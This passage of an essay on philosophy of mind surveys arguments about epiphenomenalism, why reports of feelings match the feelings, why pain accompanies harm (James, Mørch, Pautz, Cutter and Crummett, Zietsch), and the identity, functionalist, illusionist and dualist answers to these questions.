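The philosopher Robert Kirk questioned whether we could be acquainted with our feelings if they had no effects. *Dualism all the way down* (Yetter-Chappell, 2022) describes Kirk's example of tiny electrical currents that the brain produces along with feelings. The currents match the brain processes in structure, just as feelings do, and have no effects on them. Nobody could notice or think about these currents, so Kirk asked what makes feelings any different.

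Yetter-Chappell answers that feelings, unlike the currents, are parts of the person who has them. An experience has to be someone's, but an electrical current doesn't have to belong to anyone's mind. She thinks the objection arises from combining a dualist view of feelings with a physicalist view of people. That combination treats the person as a brain and feelings as something outside it. In her view, dualists should instead say that noticing an itch is itself at least partly nonphysical and contains the itch. The cook's zombie twin would then have no beliefs, only the brain activity that normally goes with them.

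This position is consistent, but it separates what the cook knows from what the cook says. Yetter-Chappell accepts that the brain processes that prompt the words are the same in the cook and the zombie. So even if the cook knows about the pain, the words are not evidence of it to a doctor in the way people usually suppose. An epiphenomenalist can say that the doctor has a different reason to believe the cook. Other people have bodies like the doctor's, so what hurts the doctor probably hurts them too. This inference is sensible, but it again assumes that the same laws apply to everyone.

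### Why people say that consciousness is a mystery

People do not only report their pains. They also say that feelings are mysterious and write books about why brain activity can't explain them. Chalmers calls the judgements behind such remarks phenomenal judgements, and argues that they create a paradox. He derives it from four claims:

1. Causal closure is true.
2. The physical facts settle which judgements people make about consciousness.
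3. The physical facts do not logically settle whether anyone is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

Here "judgement" means only a functional state, such as a disposition to say certain things, which a person could share with a zombie. If the physical facts settle these judgements and closure holds, there is a physical explanation of why Chalmers wrote that consciousness is mysterious. The explanation would also apply to a zombie who wrote the same words, so it doesn't need to mention consciousness. This makes it puzzling how the words could express knowledge, because when people correctly say that there is water in a glass, the water is normally part of the explanation of why they say so.

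Chalmers illustrates the paradox with his zombie twin, who writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness and worries about a zombie twin of his own. The twin also argues with zombie materialists, who are right about their world.

Chalmers also suggests what the physical explanation might look like. He imagines a machine that can perceive things and think about its own perceptions. If asked how it knew there was a red tricycle in front of it, the machine would probably say that it just saw the tricycle rather than list the states of its sensors, because an efficient design wouldn't give it access to them. If it went on reflecting, it might wonder why red looked the way it did. Chalmers concludes that claims about consciousness are unsurprising, even though consciousness itself is surprising.

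In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) proposed that researchers study these claims directly. His meta-problem is to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain. Strictly speaking, it is one of the "easy" problems, because it concerns what people say and judge. Papineau's account of why brain descriptions seem to leave pain out is a partial answer to it.

If we could fully explain why people believe they have feelings without assuming that they do, they might have a reason to doubt it. If psychologists can explain why people believe in UFOs without assuming that there are any, people have less reason to believe in them. Illusionists can argue the same way about felt qualities. Chalmers replies that people suppose there are UFOs to explain things such as strange lights in the sky, whereas pain is itself one of the things that needs explaining. An illusionist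 would answer that people would find this obvious even if it were false.

Chalmers also replies that a physicist could explain people's beliefs about tables in terms of particles, without mentioning tables, and this wouldn't cast doubt on tables, because the particles make them up. Such an explanation casts doubt on a thing only if the thing neither causes nor makes up anything in the explanation. Feelings would meet that condition if epiphenomenalism were true and they were not part of people's beliefs about them.

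Chalmers admits that even then the match between words and feelings looks like a coincidence. He quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that on Chalmers's theory a merely physical Chalmers writes papers that "just happen to be perfectly right, by a separate and additional miracle". Psychophysical laws would explain the match, but it would still seem lucky that the laws were ones that produced it.

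### Views on which feelings have effects

Robinson has long argued that rival views undermine self-knowledge no less than epiphenomenalism does, and *Self-Stultification Objection* (2014) describes his attempts to show this for dualism, functionalism and the identity theory. Even if he is wrong about some of them, anyone who says that pain makes the cook say "I'm in pain" still has to explain what the hurting contributes to the words.

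Key and Brown reject epiphenomenalism, but the objection still applies to them because they deny that feelings cause behaviour, and speaking is behaviour. The problem is worse for them because their evidence includes epileptic patients who screamed and then reported that they had felt no pain. Those reports are evidence only if they are a guide to what the patients felt. Key and Brown could use Robinson's reply, since in their model one unconscious process causes both the pain and the behaviour. They could also accept that feelings cause reports and deny only that they cause other behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experiments like Libet's don't show that conscious states have no effect on reports of them.

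Chalmers argues that interactionists still face the puzzle, even though they think that the pain helps to move the cook's lips. The neuroscientist John Eccles proposed that nonphysical units called psychons act on the brain. One could describe everything that psychons do to each other and to neurons without mentioning feelings, and then imagine a zombie whose psychons did the same things but felt like nothing. The psychons would therefore explain the cook's words without the fact that they hurt playing any part.

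An interactionist can object that a psychon is just a feeling, so removing the feeling would remove the psychon. This may be right, but Chalmers points out that a physicalist or an epiphenomenalist could argue similarly. Perhaps physics describes only what particles do, and feelings are what some physical things are like in themselves.

Identity theorists can say that the pain is the brain activity that produces the words, so the pain causes the report and meets the causal requirement. Chalmers thinks the paradox is almost as strong for identity theorists who also accept Levine's gap. On their view, a full description of the cook's neurons can explain the words without revealing that the neurons' activity hurts.

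His later example of the table gives identity theorists a good answer to part of this. If the cook's pain is brain activity N, an explanation that mentions N mentions the pain, whether or not anyone can tell. The cook's report is then no more doubtful than a report about a table. But identity theorists still can't show why a state that feels like this should lead people to say it hurts.

Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, argues that identity theorists also needn't see the match between words and feelings as lucky. Like Papineau, he imagines beings with silicon brains whose words are true of their own silicon states. He thinks identity theorists should regard the difference between those states and our feelings as trivial, and neither kind of state as better than the other. We are then no luckier to have feelings than to be made of carbon. Many people will find this hard to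 accept, because it makes the difference between feeling pain and not feeling it a minor difference in materials.

Chalmers now thinks the most promising option for anyone who believes in feelings is that feelings carry out the brain processes that lead people to talk about them. The cook would then say "I'm in pain" because of the pain, and a description of those processes that didn't mention feelings would be correct but incomplete. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has worked out how feelings could do this. It would still seem lucky that feelings carry out these processes if something unfelt could have done so instead.

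## Why pain goes with harm and pleasure with benefit

Like the match between words and feelings, the match between feelings and what is good or bad for the body looks like luck. Burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while eating, drinking and resting feel good to people who need them. Most people would say that evolution explains this, because animals that enjoyed burning themselves would have died out. William James noticed that this explanation works only if feelings affect behaviour, and he used this to argue against epiphenomenalism. Later philosophers have argued that most rival views can't explain the match either.

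### James's drowning animal

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), James attacked Huxley's epiphenomenalism. He wrote that the theory treats consciousness like a ship's passenger who may stay on board but must not touch the helm. He gave the best-known version of his argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

If pleasure affects behaviour, an animal that enjoys suffocating will put its head under water and die within minutes. Such animals leave few offspring, so eventually only those that hate suffocating remain. But if pleasure has no effects, an animal that enjoys suffocating will still come up for air and live as long as any other, so natural selection can't eliminate it. If epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no effects, were true, burns might just as well be pleasant and breathing painful.

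James admitted exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk, but thought that they involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal.

### Useless things that evolve anyway

Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* (2017), distinguishes James's argument from a simpler one that the philosopher Karl Popper made in 1978. Popper argued that if Huxley were right, the mind would be useless, so natural selection could not have produced it. But useless traits, such as the heart's thump and men's nipples, do evolve as by-products of useful ones. Jackson, an epiphenomenalist in 1982, thought that feelings could be by-products too. On this view, selection favoured certain brain activity for its effects on behaviour, and the feelings came with it.

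This answers Popper but not James, because it explains how animals could have useless feelings without explaining why those feelings are so suitable. It would not be surprising if the heart made a different noise, but it would be very surprising if food tasted disgusting to hungry people and they ate it anyway.

Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that critics misread James when they reply that feelings could be by-products of evolution. James himself explained many mental traits as by-products. He put the fear of heights among them because people vary widely in how much heights frighten them, and because panic does more obvious harm than good to a species so well built for climbing. By the same tests, the pains and pleasures tied to survival look like products of selection. Nearly everyone has them, and they are complex and precise, which biologists still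 regard as signs of selection. For example, biologists thought that the pecten, an elaborate structure in birds' eyes, must have a function before they had a good idea of what it was.

Klein's evidence for complexity and precision comes from an 1877 catalogue of pains by Grant Allen, whose work James cited. Passing a gallstone hurts more than chapped lips, and breaking a leg hurts more than pulling out a hair, for virtually anyone in any culture. The worse the threat to the body, the worse the feeling tends to be. Feelings also differ in kind depending on what the body needs, so people short of water feel thirsty and people short of salt crave it.

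Klein makes a good case that James had by-products in mind, but the argument from complexity is weaker. A bird's shadow can have an outline as intricate as the bird's, although selection never acted on shadows. If a single law made feelings more unpleasant as the brain's response to harm grew stronger, selection on the brain would be enough to make gallstones hurt more than chapped lips, even if the pain did nothing. A few more laws might account for thirst and salt. Epiphenomenalists would still have to explain why a stronger response to harm goes with a worse feeling and not a better one.

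### What "pleasure" refers to

Robinson, who defended epiphenomenalists' claim to self-knowledge, also has a reply to James, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He distinguishes brain events in sensory systems, such as those that give food its taste, from events in a reward system, which make an animal continue or repeat whatever led to them. He takes the word "pleasure" to refer to whatever conscious effect the reward events have. Both kinds of event affect behaviour, so selection can make them work together. When a hungry person eats, sensory events produce the taste, and reward events produce pleasure and keep the person eating. On this account, selection has matched pleasure with food even though pleasure itself has no effects.

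But this makes the match partly a matter of definition. Suppose the laws had been different, and reward events produced the feeling that a burn now produces. Robinson's definition would count this feeling as pleasure, even though people would have it with every mouthful of food and most of us would say they were in agony, whatever they called it. So the reply shows that whatever feeling accompanies reward events will go with beneficial things, but not why that feeling is a good one.

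### Whether feelings with effects would do better

James thought that if feelings affect behaviour, it is easy to explain why pain goes with harm and pleasure with benefit. Corabi disputed this in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*. Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, agreed with Corabi on this point but defended James on others.

Interactionists believe that pain affects the brain through psychophysical laws, but this doesn't settle which effects it has. Suppose the laws had made pain drive animals towards things and pleasure drive them away. Selection would then have favoured animals that found burns pleasant, since they would have pulled back and lived as long as real animals do. So selection explains why burns come with whatever feeling makes animals withdraw, but it doesn't explain why that feeling hurts.

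Physicalists who believe that feelings are brain states have a similar problem. Robinson imagines scientists discovering that pleasantness is one kind of brain event, NE1, and unpleasantness is another, NE2. Before the discovery, nobody could have ruled out that NE1 was pain, even though it makes animals approach things. The claim that pain is a brain state does not by itself give any reason to expect that state to make animals withdraw.

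A physicalist might answer that if pleasantness is NE1, it could not have been anything else, so the match was bound to hold. Corabi replies that an explanation has to make the match more predictable, and a necessity that nobody could have foreseen doesn't do that. Mørch compares the physicalist's answer to the belief that everything that happens had to happen. That belief doesn't help to predict any event, and nobody thinks that each new event strongly supports it.

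An interactionist can specify that pain causes avoidance, and a physicalist can specify that pain is the very brain state that causes avoidance. The match then follows. But an epiphenomenalist can equally say that whatever brain state causes avoidance also causes pain. Mørch adds that such claims explain little, because they list as many links as they are supposed to explain and leave open why those links hold. Papineau would say that identities don't need explaining. Mørch concedes that physicalists may be able to defend this, but thinks their list would still be too long.

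One kind of functionalist does not face this problem, because they define pain as simply a state that makes people avoid things. Pain then goes with avoidance by definition. Mørch grants that James's argument assumes, without showing, that this definition is wrong.

Robinson still thinks James's argument is formidable, because epiphenomenalists must either explain why pain goes with harm and pleasure with benefit, or show that their rivals can't explain it either. He thinks they can do both, but neither reply explains why burns hurt.

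### The match in numbers

A toy example shows how much the match supports each view. Suppose there are only two feelings, pain and pleasure, and selection has already fixed behaviour, so animals withdraw from burns and approach food. Either pain goes with burns and pleasure with food, as in real life, or the reverse. If nothing favours either arrangement in advance, each has a probability of 1/2.

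| View | What it leaves open | Probability of the actual match |
|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Which feeling accompanies withdrawal | 1/2 |
| Interactionism with open laws | Which behaviour pain drives | 1/2 |
| Phenomenal powers view | Nothing, because pain by its nature prompts avoidance | 1 |

The match therefore does not support interactionism over epiphenomenalism. It favours Mørch's own phenomenal powers view over both by 2 to 1.

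If ten pairings, such as burns with pain and rest with pleasure, each depend on an independent law, the chance that all ten are right is 1/2 to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024, and the ratio is 1,024 to 1. If one general law covers all ten, they are right or wrong together, and the ratio is still 2 to 1.

Someone who starts out thinking that epiphenomenalism is ten times as probable as the phenomenal powers view should still think it five times as probable if the ratio is 2 to 1. If the ratio is 1,024 to 1, they should instead think that the phenomenal powers view is about a hundred times as probable.

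James was partly right about this. If one general law makes anything unpleasant drive animals away, natural selection will make burns, hunger and suffocation unpleasant one after another, and all these matches will depend on a single piece of luck. An epiphenomenalist with a separate law for each feeling would need to be lucky every time. But epiphenomenalists can also propose one general law, by which any brain activity that drives animals away comes with an unpleasant feeling, and their view then needs no more luck than James's.

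All these figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how to assign probabilities to laws of nature or how many independent laws there are. In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, the psychologist Zietsch (2024) lists thirteen situations, such as touching a hotplate and eating a rich meal, and supposes that each could have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The chance that all thirteen would feel as they should is then 1 in 1,594,323. Zietsch calls this a crude illustration, and it assumes that the thirteen are independent. If one law covered all the threats and another all the rewards, the chance would be 1 in 9.

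### Mørch's phenomenal powers view

According to the phenomenal powers view, feelings have their effects because of how they feel. Pain makes people try to avoid it simply because it feels bad, and pleasure makes them try to get more of it because it feels good. Most interactionists instead hold that a law connects pain with avoidance, and that a different law could have connected it with something else.

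Mørch supports the view with a thought experiment about Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and grew up so isolated that she doesn't know pain makes people avoid things. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail and feels a sharp pain for the first time. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this one experience that the feeling would make anyone try to avoid it, unless they had some other motive.

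This would make pain unlike other causes. The philosopher David Hume argued that people can always conceive of a cause without its effect, as when they imagine one billiard ball hitting another without moving it. In a later paper, *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch argues that pain is an exception. Perhaps people can conceive of pain having no effects at all, but Mørch thinks that if pain acts through how it feels, nobody can conceive of it making someone want more of it.

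On this view, people can still put up with pain when a stronger motive overrides its power, as when the cook holds on to a burning handle for a child's sake. Mørch doesn't count pain asymbolia as an exception, because she accepts the interpretation that these patients' pain is no longer unpleasant.

If the phenomenal powers view is right, the usual evolutionary explanation works. An animal that enjoyed burns would try to stay near the fire and die young, so selection favours animals that find burns painful. This explanation uses only one general principle, natural selection, together with the way pain feels, which everyone who has been in pain already knows. According to Mørch, someone who asks why a feeling like that makes people avoid it needs only to attend to the feeling again. This is close to Levine's standard for a complete explanation, that people who understand it can't conceive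 of the cause without the effect. But it explains only why pain leads to avoidance, and we still don't know why brain activity hurts in the first place.

Mørch suspects that the view conflicts with physicalism. People have to learn the effects of physical properties by observation. For example, someone lifting a heavy object for the first time can't tell how fast it will fall. If a single pain is enough to learn what pain does, then physics doesn't capture everything about pain. To avoid nonphysical feelings interfering with the brain, Mørch favours combining the view with Russellian monism, which holds that feelings, or something like them, are what physical things are in themselves.

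### Cheek-biting, rewired brains and a candle

Zietsch agrees with Mørch that the standard views can't explain the match, but doubts that the phenomenal powers view can. One objection is that readers who imagine Maya's pain also imagine a nail through her foot, so they may be reacting to the injury. Even if they leave out the nail, they have always associated pain with damage and can't forget this to see the pain as Maya would. Mørch had answered a similar objection by arguing that people can set aside other deep-rooted expectations in imagination. For example, they can conceive of one thing affecting another at a distance, although this seems strange.

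Zietsch also claims to be a counterexample. He often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, and stops liking it only when he bites nearly hard enough to do damage. Mørch thinks masochists seek pain for an accompanying pleasure, such as sexual excitement or a rush of adrenaline, but Zietsch says he notices no second sensation. If he is right, the sharp sensation of a bite doesn't always put people off. But Mørch uses "pain" for feelings that are unpleasant as well as sharp, so she could say that a bite he likes isn't painful in this sense. The example would then show only that pain repels people because it is unpleasant, not because it is sharp. This reply wouldn't make her view true by definition, because she defines unpleasantness by how it feels and not by what people do about it.

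Another objection is that there are many ways to avoid pain. Someone with a hand under scalding water can pull it out or turn off the tap, while someone with a headache might take a pill. Pain can't make all of these happen, and no one of them suits every case. In the later paper, Mørch says the direct effect of pain is only an effort to avoid it, which may fail. She then has to claim that the person at the tap and the person with the headache are making the same general kind of effort, even though they are trying to do different things.

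Zietsch also imagines a mad scientist who rewires a brain so that pain leads to something other than attempts to avoid it. According to Zietsch, Mørch thinks this is impossible. A scientist could presumably rewire someone's nerves so that pain moved their hand towards a flame. Mørch can accept this, as long as the person is still trying to pull away.

A harder problem is that selection acts on what animals do, not on what they try to do. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, accept that it is difficult to imagine pain having very different effects on the mind, but find it easy to imagine it having different physical effects, such as putting out a candle on the other side of the world. Suppose animals' bodies moved away from things they tried to approach and towards things they tried to avoid. Animals that enjoyed burns would then try to get closer to the fire, but would move away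 from it and survive. The figure of 1 in the table therefore depends on the assumption that trying to do something usually leads to doing it.

Mørch suggests that selection might guarantee this, or that it could be a background assumption, since the rival views don't predict it either. Selection can't guarantee it, because animals with both links reversed would do as well as real ones. The background assumption is reasonable, but it leaves part of the match unexplained.

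Wright (2024), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, defends James's argument but thinks Mørch's account needs to add that the self has causal powers. Mørch's own description of pain gives this idea some support. Pain makes a person try to do something, so the person does the trying and has to be able to respond to the pain.

Zietsch proposes that people learn to find sensations pleasant or unpleasant. On this account, sensations start out neither. Animals evolved to avoid some things, such as injury, without learning to. A sensation that regularly comes with injury gains a bad association, just as a red light does if it always comes before an electric shock. The brain begins to interpret the sensation itself as bad, which makes it unpleasant. Zietsch suggests pressing a fingernail into your palm until it hurts a little, and then imagining exactly the same sensation in your eyeball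 for no apparent reason. It would be much more unpleasant there.

The example shows that what people think a pain means can affect how bad it is. But Zietsch says that interpreting something as bad is an unconscious process and needn't feel unpleasant, as when someone regards a virus as bad. He doesn't explain why applying this process to a sensation should make it feel worse rather than better. He says that by an "unpleasant" sensation we mean one interpreted as bad, but this definition, like Robinson's definition of pleasure, leaves out how the sensation feels.

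### Pautz's problem about reasons

Pautz states the problem in terms of reasons and calls it the normative harmony problem. A pain gives the cook a reason to want it to stop, and the accompanying brain activity makes the cook act to stop it. What people have reason to do and what their brains make them do regularly agree in this way. Pautz thinks this agreement is puzzling for anyone who accepts three assumptions. The first is causal closure. The second is Distinctness, which here means that feelings are neither physical nor functional states. The third, which Pautz calls essential normative significance, is that feelings give people reasons by their very nature. On this assumption, agony is bad in itself, and seeing something red and round is a reason to believe that something red and round is there.

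If all three are true, different psychophysical laws could have produced a mismatch without changing anyone's behaviour. Oranges could have tasted like rotten flesh, and people would still have eaten them eagerly and said they tasted great. Or every brain state could have come with the same feeling of floating in a lukewarm pool, and people would still have sorted colours and dodged cars, although nothing in their experience gave them a reason to. Evolution can't explain why there is no such mismatch, because it doesn't affect the psychophysical laws.

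The problem obviously affects epiphenomenalists, but Pautz argues that it also affects physicalists who think that feelings are distinct from brain states but necessarily fixed by them. These physicalists accept the same links between brain states and feelings as epiphenomenalists do, and add only that the links could not have been different. They still can't explain why each brain state comes with a feeling that gives a reason for what the brain state makes people do. They may be able to say that feelings cause behaviour, in the sense of making a difference to it, but this doesn't explain why the feelings match the behaviour.

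Pautz draws a comparison with the view that colours are distinct from the way surfaces reflect light but are fixed by it. People who hold this view also have to accept a list of unexplained links. But colours don't give anyone reasons, so there is no agreement to explain.

Identity theorists can avoid the problem by rejecting Distinctness and the claim that feelings give reasons by their nature. If a pain is a brain state, there aren't two separate things that have to agree. They can also say that a sensation is bad because people want it to stop, which would explain why people act as if they want bad sensations to stop. But then they have to deny that agony is bad in itself, and Pautz thinks it obviously is. Cutter and Crummett support him with the example of a mind that has no body but feels exactly what a torture victim feels. Its experience still seems bad, even though it can't flinch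 or scream.

An interactionist can reject causal closure instead. Cutter and Crummett discuss a proposal by the philosopher Bradford Saad that, by a basic law of nature, each experience causes whatever physical state is the most appropriate response to it. This would explain why pain goes with harm and pleasure with benefit. But as they point out, an epiphenomenalist could propose a similar law in the other direction, by which each brain state produces the feeling that best suits what that state does. Either way, a basic law of nature would be about what is appropriate, and no known physical law is.

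### An argument for God

Cutter and Crummett think that the agreement, which they call psychophysical harmony, is strong evidence that God exists. They argue that a good God would want creatures whose feelings give them reason to act as they do, whereas undirected laws could have linked feelings to brain states in countless other ways.

They also discuss the agreement between feelings and what people say about them. They imagine a machine that makes sounds and prints words. If it always printed "HIGH" after a crunching sound, that would be unremarkable, since one mechanism could cause both the sound and the word. But if it printed "HIGH" after high notes and "LOUD" after loud ones, a common cause wouldn't be enough to explain why the words were true. They think the same applies to people who say that orange looks more like red than like green. This is an objection to Robinson's defence of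 self-knowledge, which relied on a common cause.

To show how the evidence might work, they suppose that theism starts out one tenth as probable as atheism and that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists. Theism then becomes five times as probable as atheism. They call these numbers artificial but think 50 is a very conservative estimate.

Physicalists might object that if pain is a functional state, even God couldn't have made it a different state. Cutter and Crummett reply that someone who believes people can't move boulders, but then finds boulders on an island arranged in a neat circle, should conclude that somebody was there and could move them. They argue that harmony should likewise make a physicalist doubt physicalism. They also deny that many universes with different laws would explain the harmony. Many universes may explain why people find themselves in one that allows life,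 because nobody could live in the others. But people could live in a universe where pain and pleasure were swapped, so it would still be lucky that we don't.

Cutter and Crummett quote Pautz, who doubts that harmony makes it reasonable to believe in God, especially if God's existence is extremely improbable to begin with. He asks why we shouldn't believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much cheese there is, or one who loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett answer that a perfectly good God is a simpler hypothesis than one with an arbitrary taste for cheese, and that such a God would have reason to create valuable things. Mørch sets theism aside partly because of the problem of evil and partly because the phenomenal powers view offers an alternative. Zietsch offers learning as another alternative.

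The estimate of 50 is as uncertain as the other figures. In the toy example with one general law, harmony had a probability of 1/2 without God. Even if God were certain to choose harmony, finding it would only double the odds of theism, from one tenth to one fifth as probable as atheism. Cutter and Crummett would object that the example leaves out most of the possibilities, such as a law that gave everyone the same buzzing sensation all the time. Counting these would make the increase larger, but how much larger depends on how probable each possible law was to begin with, and there is no agreed way to work that out.

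## How theories of what feelings are answer the two questions

Even if brain activity N occurs whenever a burn hurts and never otherwise, we can still ask why N and the pain always go together. In an interview with Tony Sobrado for *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (McLaughlin and Sobrado, 2026), the philosopher Brian McLaughlin lists six possible answers, at most one of which can be true. Each answer also limits what the pain can do, so a theory of what feelings are has to address both the explanatory gap and the reverse question.

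### Identity theory

McLaughlin thinks brain state N always accompanies pain because N is pain. Papineau thought that anyone who fully believed this would have nothing left to ask. McLaughlin thinks it is still reasonable to ask why people are in pain exactly when they are in N, but not why N gives rise to pain, because nothing gives rise to itself. His answer is that pain and N are the same state, and researchers could justify this claim as the best explanation of the correlation.

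The reverse question is then easy to answer. Pain has all the effects that N has, because pain and N are the same state. People think about that state in two ways, but this doesn't change what it causes.

McLaughlin agrees with Levine that nobody can work out from neuroscience that N hurts. Like supporters of the phenomenal concept strategy, he attributes this to our concepts, and he expects no advance in neuroscience to change it. He can therefore offer evidence that N is the pain, but not the kind of understanding that Levine thought chemists have of boiling water.

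Chalmers sees this as a serious drawback. He thinks a connection nobody can derive from the physical facts should count as a basic law, and that calling it an identity is "more akin to theft than to honest toil".

McLaughlin replies that basic laws would have worse consequences. If a basic law links N to pain, then either physicists will have to mention pain in their basic theories, or pain will have no physical effects. He finds both wildly implausible. Anyone who shares his judgement has a good reason to prefer the identity theory, though this doesn't make the identity any easier to understand. His view also depends on a discovery that nobody has made. If some people's burns hurt without N, then N isn't the pain, and identity theorists would have to find something else that everyone whose burns hurt has in common.

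### Functionalism

McLaughlin explains functionalism about feelings by comparing pain to solubility, though he isn't a functionalist about feelings himself. To be soluble in water is to be in some state or other that makes a thing dissolve in water. In table salt, that state is being composed of sodium chloride, and other soluble things have other states that do the same. Likewise, functionalists say that to be in pain is to be in some state or other that plays pain's functional role.

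Many functionalists conclude that N hurts because it plays this role in humans, and that nothing more needs explaining. They often compare feeling with life. Biologists once suspected that living things contained a special vital force, but explaining how organisms grow, feed and reproduce turned out to be enough. Chalmers replies that people who believed in a vital force doubted only that physical mechanisms could perform these functions, and didn't think there was anything else to explain. The philosopher C. D. Broad, for example, thought that no mechanism could account for life, but he held that being alive means behaving in certain ways, and he denied that this was true of consciousness. The functionalist's claim could still be true, but the history of biology isn't a precedent for it.

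Functionalists define pain partly by its effects, but they may still have trouble with the reverse question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Gabriel Segal that beliefs and desires are dispositions, like solubility, and that dispositions have no effects. Salt dissolves because of its chemical structure, and being soluble is only having some structure or other that makes a thing dissolve. If Segal is right and pain is also a disposition, then N, rather than the pain, causes the cook to go to the tap.

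Lewis avoided this problem by identifying pain with the state that fills the role, so if that state is N, pain does whatever N does. McLaughlin's objection applies to both versions of functionalism. He thinks that beliefs and desires are functional states but that people classify feelings by how they feel. Someone who agrees with him will say that functionalists have explained what pain does but left out how it feels.

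### Illusionism

Illusionists think explanations of brain activity don't leave feelings out, because feelings only seem to exist. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares feelings with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. Scientists who met someone with this apparent power could revise physics to allow for it, explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Dualists treat feelings in the first way and identity theorists in the second. Frankish recommends the third, which means treating feelings as an illusion and explaining how it arises.

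Frankish denies that experiences have phenomenal properties, or felt qualities. In his view, people who see a tomato have a sensory state with complicated physical properties. Introspection gives them a simplified picture of this state, and they take it to have a simple quality of redness. He calls the physical property that misleads them "quasi-phenomenal" redness.

Illusionists deny that brain activity has felt qualities, so they don't have to explain why it has them or what they do. They can still say that the cook's pain sends the cook to the tap, because they think of pain as a functional state. But they have to explain why people are so sure that pain is more than that. Frankish calls this the illusion problem.

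The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the illusion to a computer desktop. Someone who drags a file into a folder controls the machine without understanding it, although nothing inside the machine looks like a folder. Dennett thought people's ideas of their inner lives are similar simplifications that help them manage themselves. He warned that the comparison has limits, since there is no inner user looking at a screen. Nicholas Humphrey compares feelings to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks just like the triangle from one angle. Humphrey thinks introspection is like that angle, and that the illusion benefits those who have it even though the felt quality doesn't exist.

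Many identity theorists, including McLaughlin, accept the weaker claim that feelings are real but aren't essentially private or impossible to describe. Frankish challenges them to say what a felt quality is without these features. It has to be more than a physical property that leads people to think they have felt qualities, or the view is just illusionism. It also has to be ordinary enough for science to explain. Frankish doubts that anything meets both conditions.

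### Whether illusionists deny the obvious

McLaughlin answers that he has felt pain, that feeling pain is like something, and that this is enough for felt qualities to be real. In 2018 Chalmers put the same objection as an argument: people sometimes feel pain; if illusionism is true, nobody feels pain; so illusionism is false. He called the argument Moorean after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1939 offered his two hands as proof of a world outside the mind.

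*Not Disillusioned* (Frankish, 2016) replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether experiences have felt qualities or only seem to. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024) defends Moore's own proof but concludes that Chalmers's version can't refute illusionism.

Whether the argument works depends on what "feel pain" means. Illusionists agree that people feel pain if that means being in the functional state, but they deny it if that means having a state with a felt quality. So the argument doesn't refute them, but the objection behind it is still strong. People look for the trick behind psychokinesis because they have plenty of evidence that thoughts don't move objects, whereas the case against felt qualities rests mainly on how badly they fit with the rest of science. Someone may reasonably be surer that burns hurt than that everything real fits with science.

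An illusion of pain is also harder to understand than an illusion of a triangle. People who look at Gregory's object have a visual experience that misleads them. Illusionists can't say that a painful experience misleads the cook into believing in pain, because that would bring back the felt quality. They have to say that the cook has only unfelt representations and a strong tendency to judge that something hurts. In his 2016 paper, Frankish defends illusionism as a research programme and doesn't propose a detailed theory of how the illusion works.

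Balog (2023) also objects, in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, that illusionism undermines the moral concerns of the people who believe it. An illusionist could answer that pain as they understand it, including distress and a desperate wish for it to stop, is still worth preventing. Whether this answer is enough depends on whether distress matters because of how it feels, which is part of what Pautz meant when he called agony bad in itself.

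### Frankish and Veit on feeling bad

A recent exchange shows how hard it is to explain feelings by their function without accepting illusionism. The philosopher Walter Veit had argued in a 2023 book that consciousness began with simple pleasant and unpleasant states in animals of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. These animals could move in many ways and had to choose between actions such as feeding and escaping. Veit thinks the pleasantness or unpleasantness of these states (their valence) let the animals compare their options on a common scale.

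Frankish (2025), in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change*, admired Veit's theory but objected to the suggestion that animals act because of how these states feel. Frankish accused Veit of putting a bureau de change, or currency exchange, in the animal's head, where the animal exchanges feelings for actions. Frankish argued that any state with the right effects would do the job, and that natural selection is sensitive only to effects. Frankish urged Veit to drop the word "qualia" and adopt functionalism.

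Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, replied that the feeling adds no causal power to the function because the two are identical. In his view, to feel bad is to be in a state that coordinates the many systems controlling a body. He kept the word "qualia" because scientists often keep a word and revise its meaning, as they did with "energy". Frankish had argued that "qualia" is different, because philosophers introduced such terms to name something that no functional account could capture.

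Veit's reply answers the reverse question, because if the feeling is the coordinating state, it does everything that state does. But Veit also says that feeling is what it is like to be such a system "from the inside". Levine would ask why it is like anything to be such a system, and neither Veit's identity claim nor McLaughlin's removes that question. Frankish can reject the question because he denies that there is a felt quality to explain.

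Frankish also asked why Veit favours a mixture of functionalism and identity theory, and which part of a feeling would not be functional on that view. Veit thinks it is too early to decide and expects scientific progress to resolve the matter. Levine's aliens feel pain as we do if feelings are wholly functional, but may not if feelings also depend on the neural material.

### Epiphenomenalist dualism

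Dualists agree with McLaughlin that the burn really hurts but deny that the hurting is N. According to a review of *Epiphenomenal Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's author, the epiphenomenalist dualist William Robinson, holds that pains and other sensations are real and cannot plausibly be reduced to physical phenomena, although everything that happens has a physical explanation. On this view, a basic psychophysical law links N to the pain, and it is a brute fact that N comes with pain rather than a tickle.

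The main reason for denying that feelings have effects is causal closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument based on Wilhelm Wundt's 1912 observation that even a simple sensation goes with very complicated nerve activity. Movements also need complicated nerve activity. If pain were a step between the two, complicated activity would have to produce a simple sensation, which would then have to produce complicated activity again. It seems more likely that the first complicated activity leads directly to the second. This argument is weak by itself, because flicking a switch can start a complicated machine that is ready to run.

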